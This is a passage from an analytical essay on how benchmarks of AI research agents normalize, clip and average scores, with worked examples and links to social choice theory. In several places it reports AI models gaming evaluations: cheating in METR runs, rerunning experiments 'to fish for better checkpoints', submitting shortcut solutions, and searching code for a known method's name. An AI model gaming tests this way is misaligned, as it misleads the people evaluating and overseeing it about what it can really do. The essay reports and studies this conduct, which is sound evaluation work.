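Instead of a distance to a human or perfect result, some benchmarks report how much an agent improved on the code it received. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, gave seven agents a simple training script for each of seven tasks, and between 40 and 120 minutes on one GPU to train a better model. With s for the agent's mean score and b for the baseline script's score, the gain on each task is

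- (s − b)/b if higher is better
- (b − s)/b if lower is better

The headline figure is the average gain over the seven tasks.

Dividing an improvement by the starting value gives different results for accuracy and error rate, even though each determines the other. If accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the gain is 0.05/0.90, or 5.6%. The same change cuts the error rate from 0.10 to 0.05, a gain of 0.05/0.10, or 50%. The results differ because accuracy is zero when every answer is wrong, while the error rate is zero when every answer is right.

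In the general formula, the baseline is the floor, and the reference point is the result that counts as a 100% gain. For an error metric, this is a perfect result. For accuracy, it is twice the baseline, which is impossible if the baseline is above 0.5. The script for predicting forest types from map data has an accuracy of 0.806, so no agent can gain more than 24% on that task. The image classification script has an accuracy of 0.343, so an agent can gain up to 192%. As a result, image classification accounts for almost half of the total for the leading agent, Claude Opus 4.7.

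If one rewrites the five higher-is-better metrics as distances from 1 and applies the lower-is-better formula throughout, the averages become:

| Agent | Published average gain | Average gain with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.302 | 0.440 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.293 | 0.431 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.287 | 0.433 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.281 | 0.423 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.233 | 0.360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.190 | 0.284 |
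| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.188 | 0.293 |

GPT 5.5 narrowly overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6 for second place, and Qwen 3.6+ overtakes Kimi K2.5. With five runs per task, the margins for second place are too small to determine the order under either version. The change in the leader's measured improvement over the baseline scripts is more striking, from 30% to 44%, even though the models it trained are the same.

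The language modeling task has the same ambiguity as the perplexity task in AI4AI-Bench. Kampa and colleagues measure it in bits per byte, a form of cross-entropy, and Opus 4.7 lowers the score from the baseline's 3.438 to 2.086, a 39% gain. Expressed as perplexity, the same improvement would be a 61% gain.

### Curves fitted to human methods

Lyu and colleagues shape MLS-Bench's curves so that the strongest human-designed method scores 0.5, which leaves the upper half of the scale for results better than any supplied method achieved.

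If the metric has a best possible value, the benchmark uses a power curve. Let p be the share of the distance from the weakest method to the best possible value that a result covers, and let p_ref be the share that the strongest method covers. The score is

p^γ, with γ = log 0.5 / log p_ref

The exponent γ is chosen so that the strongest method scores 0.5. Suppose the weakest method has an accuracy of 0.70 and the strongest 0.90. The strongest covers two thirds of the distance from 0.70 to 1, so γ is 1.71. An agent with an accuracy of 0.80, halfway between the two methods, scores 0.15, and one with 0.95 scores 0.73.

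The curve can also bend the other way. If the strongest method had an accuracy of only 0.80, γ would be 0.63, and an agent halfway between the methods would score 0.32. Late improvements raise the score more than early ones in the first case and less in the second, although the metric is accuracy in both. The curve's shape therefore depends on how good the existing methods are, and adding a stronger one would change it.

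If the metric has no best possible value, the benchmark uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out. Lyu and colleagues use only its upper half for results better than the weakest method. Let k be the agent's improvement over the weakest method, divided by the strongest method's improvement over it. The formula then simplifies to

(3^k − 1) / (3^k + 1)

An agent that matches the strongest method has k = 1 and scores 0.5. One that improves twice as much scores 0.8, and one that improves three times as much scores 0.93. No single breakthrough can dominate the average, but large differences between very good results barely affect the score. Raising k from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the score, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds less than 0.05.

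The table below applies the bounded transforms to the arithmetic task, using a floor of 0 and the published accuracy of 0.942. That accuracy scores 1 in the linear and log-distance columns and 0.5 in the power column. MLS-Bench would instead take its floor from a human method, and a higher floor makes the power curve less steep.

| Accuracy | Linear | Log-distance | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
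| 0.471 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.0002 |
| 0.759 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.937 (19 mistakes) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 0.997 (1 mistake) | 1.06 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| 1 (no mistakes) | 1.06 | Infinite | 1.00 |

An agent that reaches half the published accuracy scores halfway to the human result on the linear scale but close to zero on the power curve.

### What could justify a transform

A fact about the metric can sometimes determine which transform to use, as it does for perplexity. But such facts ensure only that different ways of reporting the same quantity give the same score, not that the first nat of improvement represents as much progress as the last. Chi and colleagues leave success rates and aesthetic scores untransformed because they regard these metrics as "already a linear utility", meaning that equal steps have equal value. That is an assumption about what people want from a model, and it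 does not follow from the definition of a success rate.

The choice of transform could also be based on effort. If every halving of the error took researchers the same amount of work, log-distance would measure that work in equal steps. Karpathy's phrase "march of nines" expresses this idea, but Lupidi and colleagues do not measure the effort behind each step on their tasks. Evidence from training data suggests that the work per halving isn't constant. Chi and colleagues note that, when developers improve a model by adding data, each further halving of the gap to the best achievable loss requires several times more text than the one before. If each halving took four times as much work as the last, three halvings would take 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 units of work, yet log-distance would count them as three equal steps.

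Other large reductions in error are easy to find, so the size of an improvement on the metric is a poor measure of how hard it was to find. The published Winogrande result of 0.854 dates from 2020 and comes from fine-tuning the language model T5-3B. In the original AIRS-Bench experiments, an agent reached 0.88 by fine-tuning a newer model, DeBERTa-v3-large, in a standard way. Kampa and colleagues found that a single detail of the training procedure decided the winner on five of their seven tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the image segmentation task by having its model average its predictions over flipped copies of each image.

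A third basis for choosing a transform is the value of the result, which depends on how it is used. If a company pays a clerk to correct each misclassified document, every avoided error saves the same amount, so the identity is the right transform. If a system must instead complete 100 steps without a mistake, and mistakes occur independently, its chance of success is about 0.003% at a per-step accuracy of 0.9, 37% at 0.99, 90% at 0.999 and 99% at 0.9999. The second tenfold reduction in errors is then worth more than the first, and the third is worth much less than either.

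Log-distance has a natural interpretation in this setting. It is the logarithm of the average step at which a system makes its first mistake. For a system with accuracy s, that step is 1/(1 − s), which is 10 at an accuracy of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Log-distance increases by the same amount from 0.9 to 0.99 as from 0.99 to 0.999, but a user who values the length of an error-free run itself would consider the second improvement ten times as valuable as the first.

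Lupidi and colleagues say they chose log-distance to match "intuitive measures of progress". The intuition is reasonable for a system that is already reliable and must become more so. It fits AIRS-Bench less well, because the highest published accuracy on any of its tasks is 0.962, and intuitions about the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 are little help in judging ELI5, where improvement means sharing a few more words with a human answer. The case is better for forecasting and chemistry errors, because ratios of error don't depend on the unit and the logarithm keeps a useless web traffic forecast from scoring 0.998. These are good practical reasons to use a logarithm, but they don't show that each tenfold reduction in error is an equal amount of research progress.

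## Choosing the zero point and the reference point

A normalized score depends on the transform and on two anchors, the task's floor and its reference point. The anchors make scores readable, but they also determine how much each task counts in the average, even when a benchmark gives every task equal weight.

### Anchors act as weights

Let aᵢ and bᵢ again be the raw scores of agents A and B on task i, and let wᵢ be the distance from floor to reference point. Over n tasks, A's mean linear min-max score exceeds B's by

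(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) / wᵢ

A lead on a task therefore counts in proportion to 1/wᵢ, so halving the distance between the task's anchors doubles the task's influence on the ranking.

For example, suppose A's accuracies on two tasks are 0.90 and 0.60, and B's are 0.80 and 0.66. A leads by 0.10 on Task 1 and trails by 0.06 on Task 2, so A has the higher mean normalized score whenever w₂, the gap between Task 2's anchors, is more than 0.6 times w₁, the gap between Task 1's. With anchors of 0 and 1 on both tasks, A leads 0.75 to 0.73. If Task 2's anchors change to 0.50 and 0.70 and Task 1's stay the same, B leads 0.80 to 0.70.

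Widths differ more than this in real benchmarks. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave ten language models between 4 and 20 minutes to build a predictor for each of four competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests. In each competition and at each time limit, the best model scores 1 and the worst scores 0. One competition is to predict which bank customers will leave, and its raw score is the chance that a predictor ranks a customer who leaves above one who stays. With 20 minutes, the best model reached 0.928 and a weak one 0.813, so the anchors are at least 0.115 apart and a raw lead of 0.001 adds less than 0.01 to the normalized score.

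In another competition, the best model had an error of 0.0562, and many others were within a few ten-thousandths of it. If the worst of the ten trailed by 0.0005, cutting a model's error by 0.0001, or about 0.2%, would raise its score by 0.2. Anchors taken from the agents' own results therefore give the most weight to the tasks on which the agents differ least. These small differences between good agents are sometimes important, but often they are mostly due to chance.

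### A third agent can reverse two others

When the anchors come from the panel, an agent's score depends on which other agents took part. In this example, A stays at 0.90 and 0.60 and B at 0.80 and 0.66, and we add an agent C that comes last on both tasks. The table shows the scores for two versions of C.

| C's accuracies | Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.10 | A | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
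| 0.70 and 0.10 | B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 and 0.59 | A | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 and 0.59 | B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A and B have the same accuracies throughout, yet A wins clearly against one version of C and loses clearly against the other. C's bad result on Task 2 widens that task to 0.56 and makes B's lead there look small. C's bad result on Task 1 does the same to A's lead. Without C, the two agents would tie at 0.50, because each would score 1 on one task and 0 on the other. (The order of two candidates should not depend on a third, according to a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous in the theory of voting.)

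Pinchuk acknowledges that the scores are relative to the range of results in each setting. The leaderboard takes each model's best normalized score across the three time limits, so different results can receive the same score. On the bank task, MiniMax-M2.1 had the best result at four minutes (0.9267) and GPT OSS 120B had the best at 20 minutes (0.9280), so both score 1.

AIRS-Bench takes only its floor from the panel, but that is enough to cause a reversal. In the example above, A and B set the upper anchors in both panels, and C changed only the floors.

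A log-distance score reduces the distortion when one extremely bad run sets the zero point, but does not remove it. On AIRS-Bench's web traffic task, the worst run's error was in the hundreds of trillions. As a result, a forecast with an error of 10 scores 0.92, close to the published method's score of 1, even though the published method's error is 0.622. If the worst run's error had been 100, the same forecast would score 0.45.

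If benchmark designers fix the floor before any agent runs, or freeze it after the first evaluation, adding a weak model won't change the ranking. Later agents may then score below 0, but this is a minor problem compared with an unstable ranking.

### What each pair of anchors measures

Designers can also choose zero and reference points from outside the panel of agents. Suppose an agent has an accuracy of 0.80 on a four-option multiple-choice task. The zero point could be the accuracy of the supplied baseline (0.60), random guessing (0.25), or the worst run observed (0.10), or the lowest possible accuracy (0). The reference point could be the accuracy of the best agent in the panel (0.85), the best published result (0.90), or perfect accuracy (1). Depending on which pair the designer chooses, the agent's linear min-max score ranges from 0.50 to 0.94.

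| Floor | Reference: best agent (0.85) | Reference: published result (0.90) | Reference: perfect result (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical worst (0) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Worst run observed (0.10) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Random guessing (0.25) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Supplied baseline (0.60) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Theoretical limits have the advantage of being fixed, but an accuracy of 0 is a strange zero point because even guessing does better. Error metrics with no upper limit have no theoretical worst score, so the designer must invent one.

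Scoring from a supplied baseline shows how much the agent added to what it received, which is what most interests someone who wants to automate research. But the score depends on how well the designer tuned the baseline, since a poorly tuned one leaves easy gains. *InnoGym* uses a stricter zero point, the best-known solution, so an agent that only matches existing work scores zero.

*AgentHPOBench* reports two scores that differ mainly in their zero point. Each of its 30 tasks starts from a published research repository. The agent sees the result of a baseline run, then gets five chances to change the training settings. The main score sets zero at the baseline result and uses the result reported in the paper or repository as the reference point. The other score, called anchor attainment, divides the agent's result by the reported result, or the reverse if lower is better.

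Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads on both measures, with a main score of 0.407 and an anchor attainment of 79.5%. Depending on the measure, it is about two fifths or four fifths of the way to the reported results. The small model Gemma2-2B has a main score of −0.001, about the same on average as the untouched baseline, but its anchor attainment is still 64.2%. Most of these agents' anchor attainment was already present in the baseline, so the main score is a much better measure of their contribution.

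In the standard version of the benchmark, the baseline and the agent's runs use about 10% of the original training budget, but the main score's reference point does not change with the budget. Part of the gap the agent must close may therefore come from its runs having less training time.

The zero point also affects percentage gains computed from normalized scores. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model to find the best input to an unknown function. One asks the model directly for the next input to try, and the other first lets it write code and analyze earlier results. On a set of mathematical test functions, the average score rose from 0.460 to 0.661, which Chen and colleagues report as a 43.7% improvement.

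Random search scored 0.216 on the same functions. If we subtract that from both methods' scores, the improvement is from 0.244 to 0.445, or 82%. On database tuning, the same change of zero point raises the improvement from 35% to 81%. The more capable method scores higher either way, but the 43.7% figure depends partly on the choice of zero point.

### Can published results serve as a reference?

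A best published result is an attractive reference point because it ties the scale to something researchers did, but the comparison is only fair if the agent could have reproduced that result in the benchmark's setting. *NatureBench* checked this by giving two models the original papers and telling them to reproduce the methods within the benchmark's usual limits of four hours and at most one GPU.

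Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result or exceeded it on 30 of the 90 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21. On the 16 tasks where both succeeded, the results clustered tightly around the published values, with a median difference of about 0.3%. *NatureBench* takes this as confirmation that its reference points are well calibrated. The clustering is encouraging, but the test for success excluded results more than 5% below the published value.

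On 55 tasks, neither model came that close even when given the paper. *NatureBench* attributes these failures to the models' abilities and the limits on time and hardware, after an audit that removed 45 defective tasks. If so, an agent may fall short on one of these tasks for lack of computing time as much as lack of research skill, and the normalized score can't separate the two.

### Clipping hides losses

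*FML-bench* measures gains as shares of a metric's theoretical range and replaces every negative score with 0. An agent that gains 0.10 on one task and loses 0.10 on another therefore gets the same average as an agent that gains 0.10 on the first and scores 0 on the other.

This rule suits a user who can always go back to the original code. But the user has to notice that the new code is worse, and *FML-bench* measures the loss on test data the agent never saw. Clipping can also turn random variation into apparent progress. Suppose an agent's changes make no difference on average, and its scores vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the benchmark clips each run before averaging, the expected score is 0.05/√(2π), or about 0.02.

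That would matter in a close comparison. *FML-bench* tested six search strategies with the same language model on 18 tasks. The leading strategy, a tree search, averaged 0.193, and a simple strategy that keeps a change only if it improves the result averaged 0.192. The difference adds up to about 0.018 over all 18 tasks, equivalent to less than two percentage points of accuracy on a single task. *FML-bench* sensibly describes the two as nearly equal.

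*AgentHPOBench* keeps losses but cuts them off at −1. On its two graph-learning tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.877, while GLM-5.1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-2.6 all averaged exactly −1.000, so all three reached the lower limit on both tasks. One of the three may have done slightly worse than the limit and another a hundred times worse, but the cutoff would give them the same score.

Even with the lower limit, a few tasks can have a great deal of influence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats Kimi-2.6 by 0.175 to 0.110 over all 30 tasks, but without the two graph tasks, Kimi-2.6 would lead by 0.19 to 0.18. Anchor attainment also puts Kimi-2.6 marginally ahead, at 70.4% to 70.1%. The limit is reasonable, since the two graph tasks might have influenced the ranking even more without it, but the order of these two agents still depends on how heavily the benchmark penalizes a bad result on two tasks.

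### Failed runs

AIRS-Bench gives a crashed run 0, so an agent's average score is its share of valid runs multiplied by the average score of those runs. With gpt-oss-120b, 32.5% of runs were valid under one scaffold and 80% under another. If valid runs averaged 0.50 under both, the overall scores would be 0.16 and 0.40. A reader who saw only those overall scores might conclude that the second scaffold produces better solutions, even though the difference would come entirely from how often it produces valid ones.

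The rule also gives a failed run the same score as the worst valid run, which may be quite good. If the worst valid run on a task has an accuracy of 0.88, it scores 0, just like a run that crashed. This is harmless on the web traffic task, where the worst forecast is as useless as no forecast.

Runs that break the rules are harder to handle because they do have a raw score. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated in some runs. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270.

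The 71-hour estimate has a very wide 95% confidence interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the runs removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR says it is especially uncertain about this measurement as a result. Time horizons don't use a floor or reference point, but this example shows how much a rule for a minority of runs can affect a headline figure.

### Dividing by the published result

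*NatureBench* measures each agent's gap in units of the published result. For a metric where higher is better, the gap is

g = (agent's result − published result) / |published result|

with the opposite sign for errors.

The gap can't fall below −1 for an accuracy, which can't be negative, but it has no lower limit for an error, which can grow indefinitely. An error twice the published one gives a gap of −1, and an error ten times the published one gives −9. Because the gap is measured as a fraction of the published result, a task with a very small published error can dominate the average.

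Claude Opus 4.7 has the best median gap of the 12 agents, −0.007, but only the sixth-best mean gap, −4.54. A single task on which its error was about 400 times the published error could produce such a mean. Across the agents, medians range from −0.007 to −0.401 and means from −2.02 to −11.76.

Submitting nothing scores −1, which can be better than submitting a poor solution. GPT-5.5 had no valid result on 14 of the 90 tasks, mostly because an automated judge rejected its solutions as shortcuts. Its mean gap is −3.14 over the tasks with valid results and improves to −2.81 when the missing results count as −1.

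*NatureBench* notes that the extreme values come from the normalization and treats the mean as unreliable. It ranks agents by the share of tasks on which the gap is above 0.1, and reports the share on which it is at least 0. Opus 4.7 leads on both, with 17.8% and 47.8%.

The requirement of at least 0 is the sounder of the two. On a task with one test set, it asks only whether the agent did as well as the paper, so no increasing transform can change the answer. (Half of the tasks have three or more test sets and average the gaps, so a large loss on one can still outweigh small gains on the others.)

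How hard the stricter requirement is to meet depends on whether the paper reported accuracy or error rate. With accuracy, no agent can achieve a gap above 0.1 if the published value is above 0.909. A published accuracy of 0.95, for example, would require an agent to score above 1.045. If the paper had reported the same result as an error rate of 0.05, an agent would need an error rate below 0.045, so an accuracy of 0.96 would pass. The low figure of 17.8% may therefore partly reflect good published results rather than weak agents.

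### Shares of the human gain

A scale is especially demanding when its zero point is a strong baseline and its reference point is a new human method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to use as a baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over that baseline, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

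Sol's figure already depended on what was counted. Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary of the same title, write that a generous assessment would give Sol 35%. But Sol's method made training much slower, and some of its improvement came from rerunning almost identical experiments until one happened to score well. The 15% figure is based on results after similar running times and excludes the gains from reruns.

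The effect of other anchors follows from the shares alone. Let r be an AI model's share of the human gain. If the baseline had been weaker by k times the human gain, the share would have been

(r + k) / (1 + k)

The effect of a log-distance transform depends on how much room for improvement the human method used up. If it removed a fraction q of the baseline's distance from a perfect result, the share becomes

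ln(1 − rq) / ln(1 − q)

The table applies both formulas.

| Choice | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 15% | 2% |
| Log-distance, if the human method removed 10% of the errors | 14% | 1.9% |
| Log-distance, if it removed 40% | 12% | 1.6% |
| Log-distance, if it removed 90% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Baseline stronger by a tenth of the human gain | 6% | −9% |
| Baseline weaker by a quarter of the human gain | 32% | 22% |
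| Baseline weaker by the whole human gain | 58% | 51% |

Sol beats Fable 5 in every row, and both fall well short of the human method. These conclusions depend only on the order of the results. The claim that Sol achieved more than seven times as much as Fable 5 is much less robust, because the two score almost the same with the weakest baseline. The choice of baseline also matters more than the choice of transform, unless the human method was nearly perfect.

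Owen's choice of a strong baseline suits the question, because a test of invention should not give credit for rediscovering what everyone already uses. But the human gain, the denominator, may then be small compared with the random variation between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs were a tenth of the human gain, the best of ten runs of a useless method would on average show 15% of that gain. Fable 5 described some of its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye say flatly that Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, so the difference between 2% and 0 means little.

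The human reference point is not typical of human research either. Researchers rarely publish attempts that fail to beat a strong baseline, and SDPO was published because it succeeded. Fifteen percent of its gain is therefore not the same as 15% of what an average researcher would have achieved with the same resources.

### When the reference points change

Published records improve, so benchmark designers have to decide whether to update the reference point to match. Suppose the best agent's accuracy on a task rises by 0.10 a year, the published record also improves, and the zero point stays at 0.40.

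| Year | Best agent | Published record | Score with the first year's record | Score with the current record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The agent improves steadily and catches up with researchers when scored against a fixed record, but it improves more slowly and remains well behind when scored against the current record. Both columns are useful, since the first shows what agents can do on the task and the second shows how far they trail researchers at the time. However, switching between them can mislead readers. If the benchmark updated its reference point only in year 3, the published scores would be 0.50, 0.75 and 0.73, and progress would seem to have stopped.

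An update can also change the order of old results. In the earlier example, agent A has accuracies of 0.90 and 0.60, and agent B has 0.80 and 0.66. Suppose the floor is 0.50 on both tasks and the published records are 0.95 and 0.70. B then leads with an average normalized score of 0.73 to A's 0.69. If researchers raise the record on Task 2 to 0.85, A leads by 0.59 to 0.56 without either agent being rerun, because B's advantage on that task is now a smaller share of the distance between the floor and the record.

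Anchors taken from the panel change with every evaluation. Pinchuk plots average normalized scores at four, ten and 20 minutes and finds that they rise with the time limit. But the best model scores 1 and the worst scores 0 at each limit, so the average would stay the same if every model improved by an equal amount. The average can also rise because the worst model gets worse. On a task of forecasting visitor numbers, one model's error at 20 minutes was 0.1075, and the best model's was 0.0655. If 0.1075 was the worst error, a model with an error of 0.070 would score 0.89. If the worst error were 0.075, the same model would score only 0.53.

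Pinchuk also counts the combinations of model and competition in which the raw result never got worse as the time limit increased, which avoids the problem. There were 23 out of 40 (57.5%). If the three results had come in random order, about one in six combinations would have qualified, so extra time probably does help. However, the models received different instructions at each limit, which may explain some of the improvement.

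Designers can avoid artificial changes in a trend by keeping every raw score and recalculating the whole series whenever an anchor moves. For tests of invention, recalculation isn't enough, because newer models may have learned the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on Epoch's task with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, and searched the provided code for that name. Owen and Bye say its score mostly reflects memory. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test, and each new generation of models will need a human method it has not seen. Those methods will differ in how far they improve on their baselines, so 15% of one method's gain may not be the same achievement as 15% of another's.

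## Averaging scores across tasks

Once a benchmark has a transform and two anchors for every task, the designer must combine each agent's normalized scores into one number. Most benchmarks use the arithmetic mean. Some use the geometric mean for part of the calculation, and *NatureBench* reports a median as well as a mean. These averages can rank the same agents differently, and each relies on a different assumption about what the tasks' scores have in common.

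### What each average ignores

Moving a task's zero point does not change how agents rank by arithmetic mean, but changing the unit of a single task's scores can reverse the ranking, as the earlier comparison of two agents' averages showed.

The geometric mean multiplies an agent's n scores and takes the nth root. If the designer multiplies the scores on task i by a positive constant αᵢ, an agent's mean becomes

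(α₁x₁ × … × αₙxₙ)^(1/n) = (α₁ × … × αₙ)^(1/n) × (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Changing a task's unit multiplies every agent's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change, and each task can have its own unit. However, the scores must be positive and their zero points must not be arbitrary. Suppose agent A scores 1 and 9 on two tasks and agent B scores 4 on both. Their geometric means are 3 and 4, so B leads. If we add 10 to every score, the means become about 14.5 and 14, and A leads.

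The median is the middle score when an agent's task scores are sorted. An agent with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 has a median of 0.5 and an arithmetic mean of 0.52. If its best score rises from 0.9 to 5, the mean rises to 1.34 but the median stays at 0.5. Ranking agents by median therefore limits the effect of one absurd result, but a real breakthrough on a task where the agent already scored above its median also leaves the median unchanged.

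The median also requires weaker assumptions about the scale. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) point out in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* that the median is permissible when all the numbers share one ordinal scale, while the arithmetic mean is not. But the tasks do have to share that scale, because otherwise rescaling one task can change which median is higher. Suppose A scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 on three tasks and B scores 0.3 on each, so A has the higher median. If the designer doubles the distance between the second task's anchors, A's scores become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and B's become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.3. B then has the higher median, 0.3 to 0.2.

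### Ratios to a reference machine

Computer engineers argued about these averages in the 1980s. To compare machines, they timed the same programs on each, divided each running time by a reference machine's time on the same program, and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, showed that the choice of reference machine could determine which machine ranked first. Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, reprints their running times for three machines, R, M and Z, on five programs. The table gives the averages computed from those times, and lower is better in every column.

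| Machine | Mean ratio to R | Mean ratio to M | Mean ratio to Z | Geometric mean ratio to R | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 40,787 |
| M | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.86 | 34,362 |
| Z | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 66,708 |

With the arithmetic mean, each machine comes out fastest when it is the reference. For example, if a machine takes twice as long as the reference on one program and half as long on another, its ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. It therefore seems 25% slower than the reference. If the two machines swap roles, the other seems 25% slower.

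Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean. The geometric mean of a machine's ratios to a reference machine equals the machine's own geometric mean divided by the reference's, so changing the reference scales every machine's score by the same factor. By this measure, Z beats M by about 1% whichever machine is the reference.

The computer architect James Smith objected that this answer is stable but wrong. In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), he argued that the ultimate measure of a computer is the time it needs for a given amount of work, so an average should be proportional to total time. On the five programs above, M finishes first and Z takes almost twice as long, yet the geometric mean ranks Z ahead. Smith found the same conflict in another of Fleming and Wallace's examples, which compares three processors on two programs that make up 60% and 40%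 of the workload. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time, and processor Y takes 10 and 80. Y is the slowest of the three by weighted arithmetic mean (38, against 28 for X) but the fastest by weighted geometric mean (23.0, against 26.4 for X). Smith called the geometric mean "consistently wrong" and advised engineers to add up the times first and normalize afterward, if at all.

He was just as critical of arithmetic means of speeds. Suppose one computer runs two programs of 100 million operations each, the first at 100 million operations per second and the second at 0.1 million, while another computer runs both at 5 million. The first computer has the higher average speed, about 50 million against 5 million, but it takes 1,001 seconds to run both programs, while the other takes 40. The harmonic mean, which here is total operations divided by total time, ranks the computers correctly. A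 benchmark that averages agents' speedups across several scripts can rank the agents wrongly for the same reason.

Smith's argument is convincing when the scores have a meaningful total. If a company runs five training scripts every day and an agent makes them faster, the company should add up the hours, weighted by how often it runs each script. In the table above, one program accounts for at least 96% of each machine's total, which is fair only if users run the programs in those proportions. But most benchmarks of AI research combine scores that have no common unit, such as misread pronouns and forecasting errors, so Smith's rule can't be applied to them. The geometric mean still gives a ranking that does not depend on the reference, but it is appropriate only if equal ratios of improvement deserve equal credit.

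Researchers still average ratios arithmetically. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four harnesses, its term for scaffolds, across several models and benchmarks. For each model, it divides a harness's score on each benchmark by the best score any harness in the panel achieved there, then takes the arithmetic mean over benchmarks. It combines models with a geometric mean because this penalizes a harness that works poorly with one model.

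Dividing each score by the best score on its benchmark before averaging lets a third harness reverse the order of two others. Suppose harness A succeeds in 60% of attempts on one benchmark and 30% on another, while harness B succeeds in 50% and 40%. B leads by 0.92 to 0.88. If a third harness scores 20% and 80%, its 80% becomes the best score on the second benchmark, and A leads by 0.69 to 0.67. A geometric mean over benchmarks would put B first in both cases, but it would give 0 to any harness that never succeeded on one of them. Zhang and colleagues found that one harness, OpenCode, stayed in first place in their checks, but they caution that the middle ranks depend on which models and benchmarks they included.

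### Why few other rules are possible

The arithmetic mean is almost the only rule whose rankings don't depend on where each task's scale arbitrarily places zero, and the geometric mean is almost the only one whose rankings don't depend on each task's arbitrary units.

A rule that puts agents in a consistent order using only their scores, with ties allowed, must rank them by their arithmetic means if it meets three conditions: it treats all tasks alike, it prefers an agent that does better on every task, and adding a separate constant to each task's scores never changes the order.

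To prove it, take an agent whose mean is m and compare it with an imaginary agent that scores m on every task. Subtracting m from all scores leaves the comparison unchanged, so we can compare the agent's deviations from its mean, d = (d₁, …, dₙ), with a row of zeros. Suppose the rule ranks d above the zeros. Since it treats tasks alike, it also ranks every rotation of d, such as (d₂, …, dₙ, d₁), above the zeros. Adding any such row to an agent's scores moves that agent up, so the sum of all n rotations also ranks above the zeros. But every entry in that sum is d₁ + … + dₙ, which is 0, so a row of zeros would rank above itself. The same contradiction follows if the rule ranks the zeros above d. The agent therefore ties with the imaginary one, and any two agents rank in the order of their means.

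The result for units follows by taking logarithms, because multiplying a task's scores by a constant adds a constant to their logarithms. A rule that must give the same ranking whatever unit each task uses therefore ranks agents by the arithmetic mean of the logarithms, which gives the same order as the geometric mean. If the tasks need not count equally, the rule ranks agents by a weighted geometric mean, a result that appears in *Determining merged relative scores* (1990).

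Aczel and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, examined many such combinations of scale types. They built on a principle of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, that a permissible change in the inputs of a formula should produce a permissible change in its output. If the inputs have independent units and a true zero, and the output is also on a ratio scale, a continuous formula must have the form

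F(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ x₁^c₁ × … × xₙ^cₙ

This is the geometric mean if we also require that the average of n identical scores equals that score and that the order of the tasks does not matter. Under the same two requirements, inputs with a common unit and independent zeros give the arithmetic mean.

### The parallel with people's welfare

Economists have studied the same problem with people in place of tasks. They wanted to rank policies that each give every person some level of welfare, or utility. The available ranking rules depend on what one can compare between people.

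Arrow's theorem covers the case where each person's utility shows only an order of preference. If there are at least three policies, and the ranking of any two may depend only on how people rank those two, then any rule that always respects unanimous preferences lets one person decide. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds when each person's utility is on an interval scale, if each person's unit and zero can be set independently.

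Two tasks are enough to see why. Suppose A beats B on Task 1 and loses on Task 2. By choosing a new unit and zero for each task, we can turn these four scores into any other four scores with the same winners. A rule that ignores units and zeros must therefore treat all such disagreements the same way. It can't make them all ties, because scores of (2, 1) would tie with (1, 3), and (1, 3) with (3, 2), although (3, 2) beats (2, 1) on both tasks. So whenever the two tasks disagree, the rule must always favor the winner on the same task.

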